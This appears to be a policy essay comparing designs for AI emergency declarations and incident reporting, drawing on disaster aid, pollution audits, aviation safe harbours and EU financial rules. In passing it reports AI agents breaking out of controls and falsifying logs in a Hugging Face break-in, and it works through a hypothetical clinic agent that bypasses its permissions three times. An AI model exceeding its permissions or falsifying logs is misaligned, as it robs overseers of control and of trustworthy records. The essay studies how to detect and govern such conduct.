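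California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, according to Newsom's executive order, and this gives any governor a reason to avoid a shutdown. But Newsom attacked Trump in his announcement for leaving AI companies to regulate themselves, and he is widely expected to run for president, according to Lost Coast Outpost. He could look decisive by proposing a shutdown power without ever having to decide whether to use it. That decision would fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law."

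Officials are therefore most likely to declare an emergency when the danger is sudden and visible and the company involved has few political allies. They could most easily avoid declaring one if a politically favored company slowly lost control of its AI, and the public might never learn that they had considered it.

### The outages of November 2026

Even an impartial official would struggle to identify an AI emergency while it was happening. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack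 had caused them. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

Five serious outages can occur in the same week by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that major institutions suffer an average of two a week and that the outages are unrelated. Five or more would then occur in about one week in 19. A president who treated every such week as an attack would declare nearly three false emergencies a year.

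AI did have an indirect part in at least one of the failures. Organizations were rushing to fix software flaws that AI had discovered, and hurried repairs can break things. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such a repair. Whether the outage counts as an AI incident depends on the definition, because it might not have happened without AI, but no model had escaped or attacked anyone.

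Under a rule based only on damage, officials could have declared an emergency over that week's grounding of flights regardless of its cause, and might then have shut down models that had nothing to do with it. Anthropic's draft requires a specified cause, so the government would have had to wait for investigators. Waiting is right if the cause is a faulty network, but dangerous if it is an AI agent that is still active.

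Attribution also gives discretion to whoever investigates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, oversees the agency that had the outage and also leads the White House task force, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. Rushed repairs may well be the correct explanation, since they are a common cause of outages. But the AI Kill Switch Act would make the director an adviser on shutdown orders, and an official who can decide what caused an event largely decides whether it was an emergency.

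## Which designs resist distortion?

The best-supported design assigns measurement to people who neither gain nor lose by the result. Researchers have tested this idea in a randomized experiment, while most other designs are supported by long use or by argument. Each design blocks only some kinds of distortion, so a good law would probably need several.

### Automatic triggers

A rule-based trigger keeps favoritism out only if the people who benefit can't change the data, the way Chinese cities changed their air-quality figures.

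The US Department of Agriculture has used a nearly automatic trigger for drought disaster designations since 2012. It relies on the Drought Monitor, a weekly map produced jointly by federal scientists and the University of Nebraska–Lincoln. If a county spends eight straight weeks in severe drought during the growing season, or any time in extreme drought, the department designates it a disaster area, and farmers there can apply for emergency loans. Under the older procedure, a governor had to request the designation and the county had to show that it had lost at least 30 percent of a crop. In July 2012 the department designated more than 1,000 counties in 26 states at once.

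The map depends partly on judgment, though. The people who draw it weigh rainfall, soil moisture and river flow, and consult local observers, some of whom may gain from a worse rating. Lawmakers can also change the threshold. One program uses the same map to pay ranchers for lost grazing, and in 2025 Congress cut the period of severe drought required for payment from eight weeks to four.

Mexico's disaster fund, Fonden, made municipalities eligible for money to rebuild after heavy rain if rainfall at a nearby weather station reached the top tenth of the daily maximums on record for that month. *Rules for Recovery* (del Valle, de Janvry and Sadoulet, 2020) compared municipalities just above the cutoff with those just below it. Crossing the cutoff made a municipality much more likely to receive money, so officials largely followed the rule. Municipalities that qualified also recovered faster,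 judging by the brightness of their lights in satellite images.

The study shows that automatic money helped, but it didn't test whether the old, discretionary system had been less fair. A weather station can also miss a cloudburst a few miles away, which leaves a flooded town with no money. Fonden's rule also couldn't protect the fund itself, which Mexico's Congress voted to dissolve in October 2020, along with more than 100 other public trusts, after President López Obrador accused them of corruption.

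A comparable trigger for AI would need a number that someone other than the developer records. A cloud company could report how many operations a customer's training run used, or an outside tester could report a model's score, and stronger duties would apply at a set value. Such a trigger would still fail when the number stopped tracking the danger. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below the 10^26 compute threshold, so even accurate measurement would have left them out.

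### Separating those who measure, declare and pay

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to have private auditors measure their pollution, and the plants chose and paid those auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed this for a random group of plants. Auditors were randomly assigned to these plants and received a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors remeasured pollution at some of them.

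Auditors under the old arrangement tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on favorable reports. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the random assignment, the pay or the repeat checks mattered most.

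Giving interested parties less control over measurement also seems to reduce distortion. Reported pollution jumped when China automated its monitors, and FEMA's damage assessments were less biased when a career civil servant oversaw them. But FEMA's assessments still favored the president's supporters, even though its staff are separate from the governors who ask for aid, so assessors who are separate from one interested party may still be influenced by another.

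Who receives the reports also matters. Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that regulators usually run the mandatory reporting systems, while agencies without regulatory powers tend to run the ones meant for learning. A regulator may prefer not to hear about incidents that make its own oversight look poor. The National Transportation Safety Board has less reason to ignore such incidents because it investigates accidents but has no regulatory powers. Companies cooperate with it partly to learn what it finds.

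A drawback of separating the payer from the beneficiary is that states that bear little of the cost of disaster aid have little reason not to ask for it. The "disaster deductible" that FEMA proposed in 2016 would have given states a reason to hold back.

Anthropic's draft bill would bar developers from tying their evaluators' pay to the results, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the client. A government could instead collect a fee from all frontier developers and assign evaluators at random, much as in Gujarat. But few organizations can test frontier models well. If there are only four to choose from, random assignment offers less protection, because a developer will meet the same evaluators repeatedly.

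### Reporting before anyone is hurt

The alternative to SB 53's injury requirement is to list types of event that a developer must report as soon as they happen, as WHO does with smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would list only events that meet three conditions: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the event and the harm it leads to. The theft of a model's weights meets all three.

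American data-breach laws offer the closest evidence. A company generally has to report a breach even if no one has yet misused the data. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1 percent on average, possibly because companies became more careful.

The same study shows how companies exploit a loose definition. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed the loophole. Developers could similarly exploit a definition of "loss of control" by describing an agent that got around its permissions as having a configuration error.

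A company can also avoid a threshold by treating one large failure as several small ones. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial firms, addresses this. It makes firms combine computer incidents that share a root cause, provided they recur within six months. It also measures an incident in several ways, so a firm can't escape by keeping one figure low. Gomez and colleagues list its main thresholds:

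- more than 10 percent of users, or 100,000 clients, affected
- more than 24 hours' duration
- two or more EU countries affected
- more than €100,000 in losses

These thresholds are low enough to catch moderate harm, unlike those in SB 53. The main weakness is that the firm itself identifies the root cause, and it can nearly always make two failures look different. DORA has applied only since January 2025, and its use in finance doesn't yet show that grouping incidents by root cause uncovers ones that firms would otherwise have hidden.

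Grouping doesn't help with harms that never stop, such as the distress that chatbots cause or worsen in a small share of their users. If any such harm counted as an emergency, the emergency would be permanent. Gomez and colleagues instead propose that a company establish how common the harm normally is, set a tolerance, and report when the rate rises above it. Banks already monitor fraud losses this way.

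Suppose a company screens 10 million conversations a week and normally finds signs of serious distress in 7,000. Chance would usually move that figure by only a hundred or so, so a week with 8,400 would clearly mean something had changed. The method is much worse at detecting changes in rare events. A company with an average of four serious control failures a year would have eight or more in about one year in 20 by chance alone.

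The baseline is the easiest part to distort. If the tolerance is 20 percent above the previous year's rate, a harm that grows by 15 percent a year never exceeds it, yet doubles in five years. A company could also change what its screening software counts. OpenAI measures "risk factors" for psychosis and other conditions, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential", so nobody can compare their results. Gomez and colleagues therefore put agreed categories first, continuous monitoring second and tolerances last. Anthropic's research suggests the effort would be worthwhile, because severe disempowerment potential appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 Claude conversations but became more common between late 2024 and late 2025.

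More monitoring also produces more false alarms. Sidhu and colleagues warn that people have to check the alerts raised by automated systems, and that this work increases as the systems grow. A company that falls behind may miss a serious failure among thousands of trivial ones.

### Safe harbours and confidential reports

A safe harbour is meant to raise v for the person who reports. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports from pilots, controllers and others since 1975. Wei and Heim credit several decisions for its success. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, had NASA run the system because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally can't use them to punish the senders, although accidents and crimes get no protection. The FAA also involved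 the industry early in the design.

The two million reports filed with the aviation reporting system show that people will come forward. The count doesn't measure how many crashes the reports prevented, and there was no comparable aviation industry without the system to compare against.

Near misses are worth collecting because they are much more common than disasters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1 percent of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82 percent caused none. If AI failures followed the same pattern, a law that covered only serious injuries would exclude more than 99 percent of incidents.

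The railroads show that copying the design isn't enough. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar program, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroads took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. AI developers may behave more like railroads than airlines. They compete fiercely, guard the technical details that others would need in order to learn from a failure, and have almost no labor unions, which help run some of the FAA's other programs. An AI safe harbour would also mostly protect companies, whereas NASA's system protects individual workers who fear losing their licenses.

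In November 2026 the White House AI task force endorsed a version of the idea. It urged federal agencies to give companies at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" if they voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Its tone had changed since October, when, according to Stan, it told AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

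Accounts differ on whom the offer of legal relief covers. Newsroom America says it is for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story, likewise links the relief to providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, and describes reporting standards for AI developers as a separate project. But LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) interprets the offer as covering AI companies whose own models carry out the attacks.

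The reading that limits it to victims has better support. On that reading, a company in Hugging Face's position could report a break-in with less legal risk, but one in OpenAI's position could not count on protection.

A planned presidential memorandum may be broader. According to Bloomberg, as relayed by 정 (2026) in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, it would tell agencies to review their policies to limit the liability of people and companies that voluntarily report a vulnerability or incident to aid recovery and prevention, including incidents that no law requires them to disclose. Agencies would have 12 months to act. Companies would still have to repair the damage and prevent a repeat. This wording could cover a developer whose own agents caused the incident.

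The public loses little when the law protects the victim of an attack, since the victim usually did nothing that a court would need to punish, but protecting the developer could mean that nobody is held responsible for the harm. Without protection, though, a developer that remembers California's suit against OpenAI may prefer to keep quiet. The Express Tribune reported that AI companies often disclosed their agents' break-outs weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

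A narrower bargain would bar prosecutors from using a prompt, honest report as evidence but let them bring a case over the incident if they could prove it by other means. Wei and Heim note that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs, and they suggest a separate system for each. For AI, that would mean a confidential channel for near misses and a compulsory, public one for serious harm. A developer might then try to report a serious incident as a near miss, so someone outside the company would have to check how incidents were classified.

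### Expiry dates and rising majorities

A sunset clause is meant to end emergencies that outlast their cause. But it does little if the official who holds the emergency powers can also renew the emergency, as U.S. presidents have done every year with the one over Iran.

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed a stronger version in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two or three months. Each further two-month extension would need more support, first 60 percent, then 70, then 80. In the House of Representatives, those thresholds would be 261, 305 and 348 votes. At the 80 percent stage, 88 members could end the emergency by refusing to extend it, whereas ending one over a president's veto now takes 290 votes in the House.

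South Africa has the best-known working example. Its constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless parliament extends it. The first extension needs a majority, and every later one needs 60 percent. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government instead declared a "national state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister renew it every month without a vote. The minister did so until April 2022. The stricter constitutional rule went unused because an easier route was available.

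Expiry dates can also end useful laws. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a model for the task force's proposal, shields companies that share information about digital threats. 정 notes that it lapsed for a time in 2025 and was due to expire again on December 11, 2026.

An order to shut down an AI model could lapse after 14 days unless a court or legislature renewed it, and each renewal could demand stronger evidence or a larger majority. This would protect developers from officials with a grudge, but the order could also lapse while the model was still dangerous. A determined minority that sided with the company could block renewal and force the government to let the model run again. The limit would also have to cover export controls and every other power that can produce the same result. Otherwise officials would use a power without the limit, as South Africa's government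 did in 2020. It responded to COVID-19 under the Disaster Management Act instead of declaring a state of emergency, which lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it.

### Reasons, deadlines and audits

Requiring officials to publish their reasons is meant to expose favoritism in discretionary decisions. Outsiders can then compare one decision with another, as India's Supreme Court did with the drought figures of three states. But officials can meet the requirement with a stock phrase, such as the "not warranted" that Illinois received from FEMA, and criticism alone may not change anything.

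The evidence for audits is better. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. In randomly chosen villages, the government raised the chance of an audit from about 4 percent to 100 percent and told the villages in advance. The audits cut missing spending, measured against engineers' independent estimates of what each road should have cost, by about 8 percentage points. Inviting villagers to monitor the projects themselves did much less on average. Auditors can judge road materials more easily than a refusal to declare an emergency, but the experiment suggests that officials behave better when they know they will be audited.

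For AI, the most useful audit would cover the events that a company examined and decided not to report. SB 53 lets companies keep these events to themselves. Suppose a developer looked into 200 events in a year and wrongly withheld ten of them from the state. An auditor who checked 20 at random would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the ten, and checking 40 would raise that chance to about nine in ten. The developer would need to keep a list of the events and the records behind them. Sidhu and colleagues caution that AI agents' memory systems may not preserve enough detail for an investigator to reconstruct what an agent did.

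California should also explain its own decisions in writing. A short explanation of why the Hugging Face break-in wasn't reportable would have shown whether the state's emergency office had considered the agents' falsified logs.

Reporting deadlines are meant to prevent delay, but they do little if the countdown starts only after the company has made its own assessment. If it starts at the first sign of trouble, some reports may turn out to be wrong. Wei and Heim suggest that serious AI incidents may call for phased reporting, with a brief notice soon after discovery and details later. The EU already uses phased reporting.

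If the government faces a deadline, officials who run out of time may refuse the request, so the law has to specify what happens if they miss it. Treating silence as approval would help a flooded county, but it would be reckless if a developer wanted permission to restart a dangerous model.

### One incident under three regimes

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent handles appointments and billing for a chain of clinics. Over four months, it gets around its permission controls three times because of the same flaw. Each time, it locks a different group of patients out of their accounts, but nobody is physically hurt.

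| | Patients locked out | Hours | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First episode | 35,000 | 9 | €30,000 |
| Second episode | 40,000 | 11 | €45,000 |
| Third episode | 45,000 | 14 | €60,000 |
| Total | 120,000 | 34 | €135,000 |

**Under a discretionary regime**, the law requires developers to report "serious" incidents and lets a minister decide how to respond. Suppose a fair observer would rate the three episodes' combined severity at 11, against a threshold of 10. Reporting would bring scrutiny, so the developer's v is −3, the sum is 8, and it stays silent. If a newspaper learns of the episodes, silence no longer protects the company, so v rises to +1 and the company reports. The minister then faces the same choice with a different v. One who wants to punish the company (+3) acts, and one who sees it as a national champion (−4) does not. The same facts can therefore end in silence, in a report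 that leads to no action, or in a shutdown.

**Under a numerical regime**, the developer must report an incident that exceeds two of three thresholds borrowed from DORA: 100,000 clients affected, 24 hours' duration and €100,000 in losses. If each episode counts separately, none exceeds any threshold. If the law groups episodes with a common cause, the total exceeds all three, but only after the third episode. The developer can still avoid reporting by attributing each episode to a different cause, or by reducing two of the totals. Leaving out patients who regained access within an hour might reduce the number of clients to 99,000, and leaving out staff time might reduce the losses to €99,000. Only the duration would then exceed its threshold, so the developer would not have to report.

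**A combined regime** uses several designs at once:

- Any agent that gets around its controls sets off a short, confidential notice within 72 hours, whether or not it does harm. The notice goes to a body that can't impose fines.
- That body, not the developer, decides from preserved logs whether episodes share a cause. If the group passes two of the three lines, the developer must report publicly.
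- The regulator can act sooner but must publish its reasons for acting or declining. Any order expires after 14 days unless a court renews it.
- An auditor checks a random sample of the events that the developer chose not to report.

| | Discretionary | Numerical, with grouping | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government first hears | When silence becomes costly, if ever | After the third episode | Within 72 hours of the first |
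| Who decides that the event qualifies | The developer | The developer, by counting | An outside body, from logs |
| Easiest way to bend it | Call the harm minor | Split the episodes or trim two totals | Call the bypass an ordinary software bug |
| What outsiders can check later | Very little | The reported figures, if published | Published reasons and audit results |

The combined regime gives the government almost four months' more warning and might prevent the second and third episodes. But the developer can still distort it when first recording events. If the developer records all three bypasses as routine bugs among 200 events that year, an auditor who samples 20 of them has only a 27 percent chance of finding at least one of the three. Doubling the sample raises that to 49 percent. Random audits are much better at catching habitual concealment than a single lie, so the auditor should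 also prioritize events in which an agent exceeded its permissions.

The outside body could also grow too close to the companies it depends on for candid notices, and lawmakers could raise the threshold from 100,000 to 250,000 after a lobbying campaign. The regime would also cost more to run, which is a serious objection to a rule covering thousands of small firms but a weak one for SB 53, because only about five companies met its computing and revenue thresholds.

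### Ranking the designs

The ranking below reflects how strong the evidence is that each design reduces distortion, not how much the design might help with AI.

| Rank | Design | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent measurement, with pay that the measured party doesn't control | Randomized experiment in Gujarat; automated monitors in China | Both concern pollution, which instruments can measure |
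| 2 | Audits announced in advance | Randomized experiment in Indonesia | Concerns spending, not refusals or missing reports |
| 3 | Reporting by type of event | Fewer complaints after data-breach laws and after states closed a loophole | Little evidence on grouping incidents |
| 4 | Automatic triggers on outside data | Mexico's rainfall rule; US drought designations | Shows that officials followed the rule, not that relief became fairer |
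| 5 | Safe harbours and confidential reports | Two million aviation reports | The rail version attracted few companies |
| 6 | Published reasons and deadlines | Outsiders exposed doubtful decisions in India and the United States | Exposure often changed nothing |
| 7 | Monitoring for abnormal rates | Banks' use of it for fraud | Nobody has tried it on AI harms across companies |
| 8 | Sunset clauses and rising majorities | South Africa's constitution | Presidents renew by habit; South Africa's government used another law |

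The order of the middle rows is debatable. Automatic triggers would rank higher on logic alone, since nobody makes a decision that could be biased, but the best study of them measured recovery rather than favoritism. Rising majorities come last mainly because so few countries have tried them. They would be easy to write into a shutdown law, and a lawmaker could reasonably adopt them on the argument alone. Safe harbours have a long and impressive record in aviation, but they require the public to give something up, so a legislature should want better evidence before extending one to the developers whose systems cause the harm.
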